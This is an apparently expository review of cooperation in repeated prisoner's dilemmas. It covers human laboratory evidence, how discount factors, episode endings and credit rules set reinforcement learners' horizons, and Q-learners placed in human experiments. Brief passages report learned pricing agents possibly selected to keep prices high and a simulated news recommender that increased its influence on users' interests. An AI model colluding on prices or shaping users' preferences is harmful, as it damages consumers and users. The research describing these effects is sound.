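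Generosity explains little of why people cooperate. People who gave away more money in a separate task also cooperated more, but only in games where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one move if the current round was the last and another if it was not. Players cooperated more when it was not the last, and very few returned a partner's cooperation in a round they knew was final.

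### Estimating strategies from choices

Researchers cannot tell from cooperation rates alone whether people punish defection, and they never see a player's full strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette infer it with a method they call strategy frequency estimation. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them in every supergame, but makes the wrong move with a small probability ε. If a person's choices match a strategy m times and depart from it n times, the probability of those choices under that strategy is (1 − ε)^m × ε^n. The researcher averages these probabilities over the strategies, weighted by each strategy's share of the population, and multiplies the results across people. The researcher then finds the shares and the ε that make the observed choices most likely.

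Suppose that ε is 0.05 and that someone makes 40 choices. The person cooperates in the 36 where nobody has yet defected and defects in the four where the partner has just defected. Grim trigger matches all 40 choices and always cooperate matches 36, so grim trigger is 19⁴, or about 130,000, times as likely to have produced them. Only the four choices to defect distinguish the two strategies, because both predict cooperation in the other 36. Tit-for-tat fits as well as grim trigger unless the partner returns to cooperation.

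The method can assign shares only to strategies on its list, so if a popular strategy is missing, its share goes to whichever listed strategy most resembles it. But the method recovered the right shares from simulated data, and in a later experiment its estimates agreed with the strategies participants wrote down for themselves.

Three strategies, always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, together account for most behavior in 15 of 17 treatments. In the 2011 experiment, the estimated share of always defect fell from 91 percent in the game least favorable to cooperation to zero in the most favorable, where tit-for-tat had 55 percent. Unconditional cooperation had a share of 8 percent or less in every treatment but one. Win-stay-lose-shift never had a sizeable share among people, whereas Q-learners often adopt it.

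These shares support the theory's basic account, in which people sustain cooperation by punishing defection. But tit-for-tat's threat to punish is not fully credible, because a player can earn less by punishing a defection than by ignoring it.

### A learning model that forecasts whole sessions

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, built a forecasting model from these regularities. They added newer experiments to the survey's repeated games, for a total of 161 sessions and 2,612 participants. In their model, only the opening move of a supergame responds to the game and to experience:

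probability of opening with cooperation = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βΔ + e)))

Here Δ is δ minus the risk threshold, and e is the player's accumulated experience, which starts at zero. After each supergame, e rises by λV if the player opened with cooperation and falls by λV if they opened with defection, where V is the player's total normalized payoff from that supergame. In later rounds, everyone cooperates with fixed probabilities, estimated at 0.995 after mutual cooperation, 0.355 after one player defected and 0.012 after mutual defection. The model's only parameters are these three probabilities and α, β and λ.

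The estimates are α = −0.27, β = 1.29 and λ = 0.18. In a game with g = l = 2 and δ = 0.8, which is exactly at the risk threshold (Δ = 0), a newcomer opens with cooperation 43 percent of the time. After a five-round supergame of mutual cooperation, V is 5 and the probability rises to 66 percent. If the newcomer instead defects on a cooperator and four rounds of mutual defection follow, V is 3 and the probability falls to 31 percent.

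The same mechanism explains why luck in supergame length affects behavior, because an opening defection brings its gain at once, while the gain from an opening cooperation grows with every further round. The mechanism also means that people with identical learning rules can behave very differently if some happen to meet defectors early. In the fitted model, learning accounts for about 88 percent of the differences between treatments in opening moves by the last supergame, and the direct effect of Δ accounts for the rest.

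The fixed probabilities for later rounds are a simplification, but the data resemble them. People cooperated 97 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, 31 percent after only the partner had defected, 33 percent after only they had defected, and 5 percent after mutual defection. The 31 percent fits poorly with the strategy estimates above, since both grim trigger and tit-for-tat would defect there. Yves Breitmoser concluded in 2015 that most experienced players randomize after such rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette disagree, because five fixed strategies reproduce every choice in 84 percent of play in supergames that lasted more than one round (excluding the first four supergames). But most supergames are short and contain few mixed outcomes, so that figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that models in which people learn fixed strategies predicted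 behavior less accurately.

They tested the model by fitting it to 90% of the sessions and predicting average cooperation in the rest. The predictions used the payoffs, δ, and the number and length of the supergames, but none of the choices in the session. In a harder test, they divided the games into five groups by how δ compares with the thresholds, and predicted each group from the other four. A third test used the first halves of some sessions to predict the second halves of others. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

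| Method | New sessions | New kinds of game | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same average for every session | 23 | 30 | 26 |
| Straight line in Δ | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Learning model | 12 | 13 | 15 |

A linear function of Δ captures most of the predictable variation in cooperation. The learning model's advantage over machine learning is negligible for new sessions, just short of statistical significance for new kinds of game, and significant for second halves. Adding parameters for a second type of player reduced the learning model's error only slightly, and adding parameters for learning in later rounds did not reduce it.

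### When people know their partner's strategy

These results don't show how much defection comes from doubt about the partner and how much from other causes. An experiment by Duffy and colleagues helps separate the two. Participants knew they faced a grim-trigger computer, and the screen showed its next move before they chose their own. The payoffs give g = 1, so cooperating is optimal whenever δ is above 0.5. The 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 supergames, with δ ranging from 0.1 to 0.7.

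First-round cooperation among the students rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the survey's estimates that cooperation between pairs of people in the same game would rise only from 46 to 56 percent among newcomers, and from 16 to 63 percent after 25 supergames. Removing strategic uncertainty therefore increases the response to δ more than a full session of practice does. The online workers responded less than the students, going from 26 to 74 percent.

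A quarter of the students defected at δ = 0.7, where cooperating was clearly better. At δ = 0.4, more than half opened with cooperation, although defecting was better. In another group of students, who played longer games, cooperation reached only 78 percent at δ = 0.85. Some of the shortfall in cooperation in human pairs is therefore not due to doubts about the partner.

Students made two notable kinds of error in later rounds. About half cooperated at least once after they had defected, which can never help against grim trigger. Many also began by cooperating and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round. This is a form of the gambler's fallacy, because the chance of ending is the same after every round. This pattern became more common with practice, rising from 10 to 14 percent of the students' supergames between the first and second halves of the session. In a game between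 two people, an observer could easily mistake such a guess for a loss of trust.

### When people know which round is last

When people knew which round was last, they evidently took it into account from their first move. In Dal Bó's four-round games, cooperation started at 35 percent and fell to 22 percent in the second round. In games with a random ending and the same expected length, it started at 46 percent.

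Backward induction predicts no cooperation in a game of known length, whatever the payoffs. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that initial cooperation depends strongly on the payoffs and the number of rounds. Basin size, adapted to a fixed number of rounds, explains an important part of this variation. With practice, people settle on cooperating conditionally up to some round and defecting from then on. That round comes earlier as they play more supergames. Cooperation unravels from the end, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that a typical laboratory session ends before it disappears.

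In these fixed-length games, cooperation always drops close to zero in the last round, while Dal Bó and Fréchette report no comparable collapse under a random ending. The change in cooperation within a supergame is a better sign of a known ending than the average level. In a public-good experiment by Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues, contributions were no higher under a random ending, but they fell more between the first and last rounds when people knew the length.

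### Reading a forecast off the evidence

The simplest way to forecast cooperation is to subtract the risk threshold from δ and look up the cooperation rates in earlier sessions with a similar difference. Each rate is an average over all rounds of a session, from the data that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder assembled. Nine in ten sessions fell between the low and high values.

| Position of δ | Low | Median | High |
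|---|---|---|---|
| Below the equilibrium threshold | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| Between the two thresholds | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Up to 0.15 above the risk threshold | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.15 to 0.3 above | 30% | 55% | 74% |
| More than 0.3 above | 44% | 65% | 83% |

In the game with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and δ = 0.8, the risk threshold is 0.65, so δ is 0.15 above it, on the border between two rows. A reasonable forecast is that people will cooperate in about half of all rounds, though anything from 15 to 75 percent would be unsurprising. For first-round cooperation, the survey's equation gives 64 percent by the fifteenth supergame. In the first supergame, the survey's estimates give 56 percent and the learning model gives 48 percent.

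Most of the remaining error comes from differences between groups playing the same game. Average cooperation in the second half of sessions varied between such groups with a standard deviation of about 14 points. The learning model's typical error for the same period was 15 points, so a better formula based on payoffs and δ could be only slightly more accurate.

Longer sessions would not necessarily narrow the range. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 10,000 supergames among 14 players in the game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5, which is 0.11 above its risk threshold. In 90 percent of runs, cooperation ended between 0 and 79 percent. With 1,000 players the range was 24 to 60 percent, and it shrank to 44 to 49 percent only when every supergame also had exactly the expected length. Near the risk threshold, a single group is therefore weak evidence about a game, however long the group plays.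 If groups differ by 14 points, averaging four independent groups reduces that part of the error to 7 points.

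## Where the time horizon sits in training

In the formulas so far, δ could be either the chance of another round or the rate at which a player discounts later points. A reinforcement learner can have both, because the environment determines whether another round takes place and the learning rule determines how much later points count. From here on, δ means only the continuation probability, and γ means the learner's discount factor. The thresholds apply to a combination of the two, and the way a training program ends its episodes can change that combination even if δ and γ stay the same.

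### The Q-learning update

Let Q(s, a) be a Q-learner's stored estimate of the long-run points from taking action a in situation s. After each round the learner revises only the estimate for the move it just made:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

| Symbol | Meaning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| s | The situation before the move, usually both players' moves in the previous round |
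| a | The move just made, cooperate or defect |
| α | The learning rate, which sets how far one round shifts the estimate |
| r | The points from the round just played |
| s′ | The situation that the round led to |
| max Q(s′, a′) | The higher of the two estimates for that new situation |
| γ | The discount factor |

The expression in parentheses after α is the target, and each update moves the estimate part of the way toward it. Suppose the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, γ is 0.9, and the learning rate α is 0.15, as in the main experiments of Kasberger and colleagues. If a learner values continued cooperation at 20, another round of mutual cooperation gives a target of 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and the estimate rises to 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 21 = 20.15. As cooperation continues, the estimate approaches 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. With γ = 0, it would approach 3 while the estimate for defecting on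 a cooperator would approach 5, so the learner would come to defect even in a game that never ended.

Each update reaches only one round ahead, so points from the tenth round influence the first move through a chain of stored estimates, each corrected using the next. Correcting one estimate with another is called bootstrapping, and a learner needs many rounds of it before its estimates reflect the horizon that the discount factor γ allows.

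In Kasberger and colleagues' main experiments, each pair played one unbroken supergame throughout training. The continuation probability was therefore 1, and the horizon depended only on γ. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, analyzed this case mathematically. Their two learners take turns finding the best reply to each other's current strategy. Of the 16 fixed rules for responding to the previous round, only three can generally be stable when both learners use them. Always defect is stable at any γ, grim trigger if γ exceeds g/(1 + g), and win-stay-lose-shift if γ exceeds g. The same conditions apply to players who reason about the game.

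With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger needs a γ above 0.5 to be stable, while win-stay-lose-shift needs one above 1, which is impossible. These payoffs therefore rule out a stable version of win-stay-lose-shift, which Q-learners often adopt in other games. Even when γ is high enough for a cooperative strategy to be stable, learners may not reach it. In the simulations in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), cooperation lasted only if γ was high and the learning rate was low.

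### The effective discount factor

Now let the supergame end at random. With probability δ there is another round, and the target is r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). With probability 1 − δ there isn't, and the target is r alone. The average target is

δ × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)) + (1 − δ) × r = r + γδ × max Q(s′, a′).

A payoff k rounds ahead arrives with probability δ^k, and the learner multiplies it by γ^k, so its expected weight is (γδ)^k. The learner therefore has the same incentives as in an endless game with a discount factor of γδ, which is called the effective discount factor.

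With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the temptation g is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 and the loss l is (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 and the risk threshold is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The table shows four learners in an environment with δ = 0.8.

| γ | Effective discount factor | Above equilibrium threshold (0.5)? | Above risk threshold (0.6)? | Basin size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | 0.14 |
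| 0.9 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | Yes | No | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | No | No | 1.00 |

For γ = 0.7, the basin size is (0.44 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.44 × 1.5) = 0.22/0.34 = 0.65. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if at least 65 percent of partners are conditional cooperators, compared with 24 percent for γ = 0.9. Someone who knew only the continuation probability would make the same forecast for all four learners. In this environment, a learner needs a discount factor of at least 0.625 to reach the equilibrium threshold and 0.75 to reach the risk threshold (each threshold divided by δ). If δ is below 0.5, no discount factor is high enough to reach either threshold.

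A developer can easily count the horizon twice by copying a human experiment with a continuation probability of 0.9 and also giving the learner a discount factor of 0.9. The effective discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.81. In the game with R = 32 from the grid of twelve, this puts the learner just below the risk threshold of 0.82, and the basin grows from 0.22 to 0.52. The developer can reproduce the human game with either random endings and γ = 1 or an endless game and γ = 0.9.

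Settings with the same product of δ and γ give the same incentives, but they may not be equally easy to learn from. A learner with a δ of 0.8 and a γ of 0.9 starts a new supergame every five rounds on average, compared with every ten if the values are swapped, so it gets twice as much practice at opening moves.

### When the product is wrong

The derivation assumes that the value of the future drops to zero when a supergame ends. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (White, 2016) describes a way to ensure this when training runs as one continuous stream, which is to set the discount factor to 0 for the single step from the end of one episode to the start of the next. Otherwise, the target for the last round with one partner includes the estimated value of the first round with another.

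This mistake is harmless if every supergame opens in the same neutral situation and the next partner's behavior doesn't depend on what just happened. The extra value then raises the estimates for cooperation and defection equally, so the choice between them still depends on γδ. The mistake matters if earlier play affects the next opening, as when a program matches the same two learners again without clearing the record of their last moves. A defection at the end of one supergame then brings punishment at the start of the next, so the effective discount factor is γ instead of γδ. For the learner with γ = 0.9, this raises the factor from 0.72 to 0.9 and shrinks the basin from 0.24 to 0.06.

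Even a clean reset may leave supergames linked if the pool of partners is small, because a defection can spread from partner to partner and eventually return to the player who started it. Experiments with people can rule this out with a "turnpike" schedule, which prevents any such chain from returning. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people's opening moves were no different under this schedule than under random rematching. Learners that play millions of supergames have far more opportunity to pick up such a link, so the human result is only weak evidence that the link won't affect them.

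The product also fails when the players' moves affect whether the game continues. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a chatbot, where the length of a conversation depends on the chatbot's decisions and the user's responses. If customers leave after a bad deal, δ is lower after defection than after cooperation, so there is no single effective discount factor. Subtracting P from every payoff can then change the learner's incentives, because it gains from prolonging the game when all payoffs are positive and from ending it early when all are negative.

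### Time limits and training cut-offs

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of limit. The limit may be part of the task, in which case nothing after it matters and the last target should be r. Or the developer may be restarting the environment only to give the learner more varied experience. The task would otherwise have continued, so its later rewards should still count, and the last target should be r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), as in any other round.

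| How the episode ends | Target in the last round | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as part of the game | r | γδ for each round ahead |
| At a fixed round that the learner can identify | r | Falls each round and is zero in the last |
| At a fixed round that the learner can't identify | r | An average over rounds, which depends on the algorithm |
| At a cut-off in an otherwise endless game | r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) | γ for each round ahead |

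Pardo and colleagues tested the difference on simulated robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward indefinitely. Their agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps, but at each cut-off it still counted the reward it expected to follow, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Agents that treated the cut-off as a real ending did much worse on the long task.

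By the same reasoning, two learners that train in ten-round episodes can have the incentives of an endless game or of a ten-round game, depending on what one line of code adds to the reward in the tenth round. The episode length and γ would be the same in both versions, so a developer has to check that line to know which horizon applies.

If the episode always ends after the tenth round but the learner cannot tell which round it is in, the ending looks random to it. Pardo and colleagues note that the apparent chance of ending depends on the learner's own behavior, because that behavior affects which situations come up late in the episode. Suppose γ is 1 and two learners cooperate throughout. About one update in ten has no future value in its target, so a Q-learner's estimates come to resemble those for a continuation probability of 0.9, with nine more rounds expected. But averaged over the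 ten rounds, only 4.5 rounds are actually left. An algorithm that uses the total of later rewards, such as REINFORCE, would learn from this smaller number, so the Q-learner's apparent horizon is about twice as long in the same environment.

### What a visible round number changes

Pardo and colleagues use a small problem to illustrate the effect of a clock. An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump, earn 1 point, and then lose a point in every remaining step. The best plan is to wait and jump in the last step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this plan. Without a clock, every step looks the same to the agent, and the best it can do is never jump.

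If a learner playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma can observe the round number, it keeps separate estimates for each round. The estimates for round ten are trained only on that round's payoff, so defection ends up with a higher estimate than cooperation. Defection can then spread to earlier rounds, giving the same result as backward induction without the learner reasoning it through.

That takes much more experience. A Q-learner with a separate opening situation has five situations and ten estimates without a counter, but 37 situations and 74 estimates with a counter in a ten-round game. It must also learn the value of defection in each late round by exploration. Cooperation in early rounds may therefore last through an entire training run, as it does through a typical laboratory session with people.

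When the ending is random, a round counter should make little difference to incentives, because the expected future is the same after every round. But programs often cap the number of rounds. With a continuation probability of δ = 0.9 and a cap of 20 rounds, 13.5 percent of supergames reach round 20, which is often enough for a learner that can see the counter to discover that defecting there is safe. The cap then has the same effect as any other known last round.

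An agent may be able to work out how much time is left even when its input omits that number. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can measure elapsed time itself, which is enough to infer the time left if the time limit never varies. A language model that receives the full record of play can count the rounds in it, but a Q-learner that sees only the previous round has no such record to count.

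### Credit for a round or for the whole episode

Policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO, adjust the probabilities of moves rather than choosing moves by comparing stored estimates. After the agent plays one or more supergames, training makes each move more or less likely depending on a score for that move. The developer sets the horizon by deciding which rewards go into the score.

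Suppose a supergame happens to last five rounds and the partner plays grim trigger. A learner that always cooperates earns 3 in every round. If it defects from the third round on, it earns 3, 3, 5, 1 and 1. The table gives the score for the move in round three under four rules.

| Rewards credited to the move | Cooperate | Defect | Favored move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own round only | 3 | 5 | Defect |
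| Its own and later rounds, γ = 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.75 | Defect |
| Its own and later rounds, γ = 0.9 | 8.13 | 6.71 | Cooperate |
| The whole episode | 15 | 13 | Cooperate |

Crediting a move only with the points from its own round is equivalent to setting γ to 0. Crediting it with the points from the whole episode is equivalent to setting γ to 1, because the points earned before a move can't depend on it, so they add noise but favor neither choice on average. In the example, the two cooperative moves before the defection also receive the low score of 13, although they didn't cause it. With whole-episode credit and random endings, the effective discount factor is δ. The same arithmetic applies when the policy is a language model and each move is one of its replies.

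Dividing the total reward by the number of rounds makes long and short episodes comparable, but it also shortens the effective horizon because short supergames then count as much as long ones. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation averages 3 points a round, while defecting from the start averages 1 + 4/N in a supergame of N rounds, which is highest when N is small. Cooperation has the higher expected score only if the expected value of 1/N is below one half. With random endings, that requires a continuation probability δ of about 0.72, whereas 0.5 would be enough if the learner maximized the total.

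PPO has another setting, usually called λ, that can temporarily shorten the horizon. In the version Pardo and colleagues used, the score combines observed rewards with estimates of later value, and λ determines how quickly the weight shifts to the estimates. If the estimates are accurate, λ doesn't affect incentives. Early in training, however, they carry little information, so each extra round of delay multiplies a reward's weight by about γλ instead of γ. Common values such as γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 give about 0.94, so a learner could settle into defection before its estimates reflect the full horizon.

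### Random endings and shrinking payoffs in the laboratory

Experimenters face similar choices when they pay participants. Paying for one randomly chosen round gives people the same incentives as the per-round average above. Dal Bó and Fréchette advise firmly against it. Paying only for the last round is safe in theory, because round t is the last with a probability proportional to δ^(t − 1), the weight it should have. Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues compared this method with paying for every round and found similar behavior under both.

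Shrinking the payoffs from round to round is the laboratory counterpart of a learner's γ. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared four designs:

- The standard random ending.
- A fixed number of rounds with shrinking payoffs, followed by a random ending.
- A fixed number of rounds with shrinking payoffs, followed by a one-shot coordination game whose payoffs stand in for the rest of the supergame.
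- Random endings in blocks. People play a whole block of rounds before learning whether the supergame ended during it, and they earn money only for rounds up to the ending.

Fréchette and Yuksel ran each design with one set of payoffs that allowed cooperation in equilibrium and another that did not. People cooperated significantly more with the first set in all four designs. The difference was largest under the standard random ending and smallest when shrinking payoffs preceded a random ending. In the design with the coordination game, choices in that game hardly depended on whether the partner had cooperated in the previous round, so people were apparently not using the game to reward or punish.

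In theory, these methods are equivalent for risk-neutral players, but people evidently respond more strongly to some than to others. This matters when comparing people with machines. Apart from one-shot games, the pooled human data come entirely from games that end at random, whereas the horizon of a Q-learner in an unbroken supergame is set entirely by its discount factor, γ. The direction of a human result should therefore carry over to Q-learners more reliably than its size.

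### Horizons from an outer training loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting the discount factor γ to 0, the obvious way to make a learner ignore the future, can fail if a second optimization process operates on top of the first. In their test, an agent plays a kind of prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. Steady cooperation yields 0 points a round and steady defection yields −0.5, but an agent should cooperate only if γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0, ordinary REINFORCE learners almost always defected.

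Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. This outer loop trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best. The rewards and γ stayed the same, but the learners often came to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher when the outer loop compared learners, so it was more likely to be copied.

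Two mechanisms seem to produce cooperation. The first is that the outer loop optimizes over a longer period than the inner one. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over several rounds, cooperation appeared again, but not when the period was a single round. The second is a correlation, which they use to explain why population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards that it did not cause.

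Results from a Q-learner with γ = 0, 10 percent exploration and no outer loop support the second explanation. It mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. In all these tests the agent played only against its own past actions, so they don't show how often two separate learners would do this. But Kasberger and colleagues cite several studies in which Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds reached cooperative outcomes, even though mutual defection was the only equilibrium.

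A developer who trains many pricing agents and keeps the most profitable is also running an outer loop. If profits depend on how rivals responded to earlier prices, this selection could favor agents that keep prices high, whatever discount factor they trained with. Krueger and colleagues propose moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. In a repeated game, this would mean changing partners every round. In most of their tests, the method brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, though with ten learners and an interval of one round it still reached 20 percent at times. The method did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had increased the system's influence on its users' interests.

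## Q-learning agents placed in the human experiments

Kasberger and colleagues had Q-learners play the twelve games described earlier, in which the reward for mutual cooperation, R, is 32, 40 or 48 and the horizon is 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. The horizon is the continuation probability δ for people and the discount factor γ for the Q-learners, which play one endless supergame.

### Twelve games, two kinds of player

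Eight of the twelve games already had human data. For the other four, with R at 40 or 48 and δ at 0.9 or 0.95, Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each person played up to 15 supergames and changed partners within a group of ten after each one.

The Q-learners remember one round and have a learning rate of 0.15. These baseline settings come from a 2020 study of pricing algorithms by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. At first every move is random. The probability of a random move then halves about every 1,330 rounds, and by round 9,000 it is below 1 percent. On average, a learner tries each move in each situation about 20 times through random moves alone. Training stops once neither learner has changed its preferred move in any situation for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The pair then plays 1,000 more rounds without learning,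 and these rounds give the cooperation rate. Each figure for Q-learners below is an average over 1,000 pairs.

The table lists the games from smallest basin to largest. The last column is for learners that explore much longer, trying each move in each situation about 1,000 times by chance.

| R | Horizon | Basin size | People | Q-learners, baseline | Q-learners, high exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
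| 48 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.35% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
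| 32 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The theory predicts the direction of the effects well. Baseline Q-learners cooperate more when R or γ is higher, with one exception at R = 48, where cooperation falls from 66 to 60 percent as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Cooperation also falls almost steadily as the basin grows. By contrast, GPT-3.5 responded to neither R nor the horizon in an earlier version of the paper.

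People cooperated more than the baseline Q-learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. On average, people cooperated 54 percent of the time and Q-learners 25 percent. The largest gap was at R = 40 and a horizon of 0.75, where people cooperated in 60 percent of rounds and Q-learners in about 0.3 percent. Yet a player in that game needs to be only 27 percent confident of meeting a conditional cooperator for cooperation to be worthwhile.

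The risk threshold corresponds to a basin of one half. It separates the games fairly well for people, who cooperated at most 21 percent of the time in games that don't meet it and at least 36 percent in games that do. Nine games meet the threshold, but baseline Q-learners cooperated in more than half of all rounds only in the three with basins of 0.06 or less. Meeting the threshold therefore seems to be necessary for Q-learners to cooperate, but far from sufficient.

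If anything, the comparison favors the Q-learners, because they had finished training, while the human figures include the first supergames, when participants were still learning. In the four new games, people's cooperation rose from 68–73 percent in the first supergame to 86–99 percent in the last.

Those first-supergame figures also suggest why the levels differ. A person playing for the first time is likely to meet someone willing to cooperate, but a Q-learner meets a partner that moves at random. The best reply to random moves is to defect every time, because that partner does not reward cooperation or punish defection. So the first thing each learner can discover about the other is that defection earns more. Cooperation has to emerge later, as random moves become rarer, and apparently does so only when the payoffs are very favorable.

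### Exploration, learning rate and memory

Longer exploration left average cooperation over the twelve games almost unchanged at 26 percent, although a learner with better estimates might be expected to find profitable cooperation more often. Outcomes became more extreme, with cooperation rising to between 81 and 91 percent in the three games with the smallest basins and falling, or staying at zero, in the other nine.

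In two games, with R at 40 or 48 and γ at 0.95, the high-exploration learners cooperated 2 and 4 percentage points more than people did on average over the whole session. But in their last supergame, people cooperated 93 percent of the time in both games, more than the learners' 85 and 91 percent. There is stronger evidence that learners that remember two rounds cooperated more than people, since they reached 97 and 100 percent.

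Longer exploration favors win-stay-lose-shift. Among one-round learners in the four games with R of at least 40 and γ of at least 0.9, it becomes the most common strategy once a learner tries each move at random about 100 times. Kasberger and colleagues count win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium in the game with R = 32 and γ = 0.95, but note that 92 percent of high-exploration learners always defect there. By the condition given earlier, γ ≥ g, win-stay-lose-shift isn't an equilibrium in that game, because g is 2.57.

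This explains much of the sharper divide. At baseline exploration, pairs cooperated 38 percent of the time in the same game, partly through strategies that a better-informed learner would abandon. When the agents explored thoroughly, they discovered the gain from defecting, and cooperation dropped to 8 percent. Someone who wants Q-learners to cooperate should therefore check whether a forgiving strategy is stable in the game before increasing exploration.

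The learning rate has no consistent effect. With R = 40 and γ = 0.9, cooperation was about 16 percent at a learning rate of 0.05, 39 percent at 0.15 and 20 percent at 0.25. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) gives an exact relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether learners without memory end up cooperating, but no such formula exists for the learners here.

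Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) studied a related setting mathematically in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*. Their learners hold their behavior fixed for a batch of rounds and revise it between batches, either switching at once to the best reply they have found or moving toward it gradually. The speed of revision affects how often learners arrive at grim trigger instead of always defect, though it does not change which strategies are equilibria. Slower revision can favor either strategy. They also cite work by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn, who found that the noise from learning on limited batches roughly doubles the frequency of cooperation. Payoffs and γ can therefore show where cooperation is stable, but how often learners reach it depends on details of the algorithm that neither threshold includes.

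Memory matters less than R and γ. At baseline exploration, remembering more rounds usually reduced cooperation in the most favorable games. With R = 48 and γ = 0.95, cooperation fell from 60 percent with one round of memory to 49 percent with two and 46 percent with three. Learners with longer memories explored for longer, so these comparisons already account for the larger number of situations.

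The starting estimates also matter somewhat. In the same game, cooperation rose from 60 to 75 percent when the learners' initial estimate for every move was the payoff from exploiting a cooperator forever. But people still cooperated more than the learners under every combination of five learning rates, five amounts of exploration and three memory lengths. Their average lead over the twelve games stayed between 20 and 50 percentage points.

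### Cooperating only after mutual defection

With one round of memory, a learner's strategy can be read from its stored estimates by checking which move has the higher value in each of the four situations. The table gives the share of baseline learners that adopted each strategy in the four games with the most cooperation.

| Strategy | R = 40, γ = 0.9 | R = 48, γ = 0.9 | R = 40, γ = 0.95 | R = 48, γ = 0.95 |
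|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43% | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 7% | 56% | 9% | 64% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 18% | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 8% | 19% | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 11% | 13% | 7% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 18% | 7% | 18% | 10% |

In these four games, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger account for 83 to 95 percent of people's estimated strategies. No Q-learner adopted grim trigger, and people used neither of the two "shift" strategies.

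Kasberger and colleagues appear to be the first to document win-shift-lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players defected in the previous round and defects otherwise. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half the rounds. With R = 48 they earn an average of 36.5 points a round, compared with 48 for steady cooperation. The strategy also explains why cooperation at R = 48 oddly drops when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, because its share grows from 56 to 64 percent.

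The cycle probably starts when both learners have settled into defecting in every situation. As random cooperation dies out, defecting earns fewer points, and its estimated value after mutual defection falls. If it falls below the estimate for cooperating, the learner cooperates. That would usually earn it the sucker's payoff, but if the partner switches at about the same time, both receive 48 points, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection rises. Neither has learned to cooperate after mutual cooperation, so both defect in the next round and then cooperate again in the round after that.

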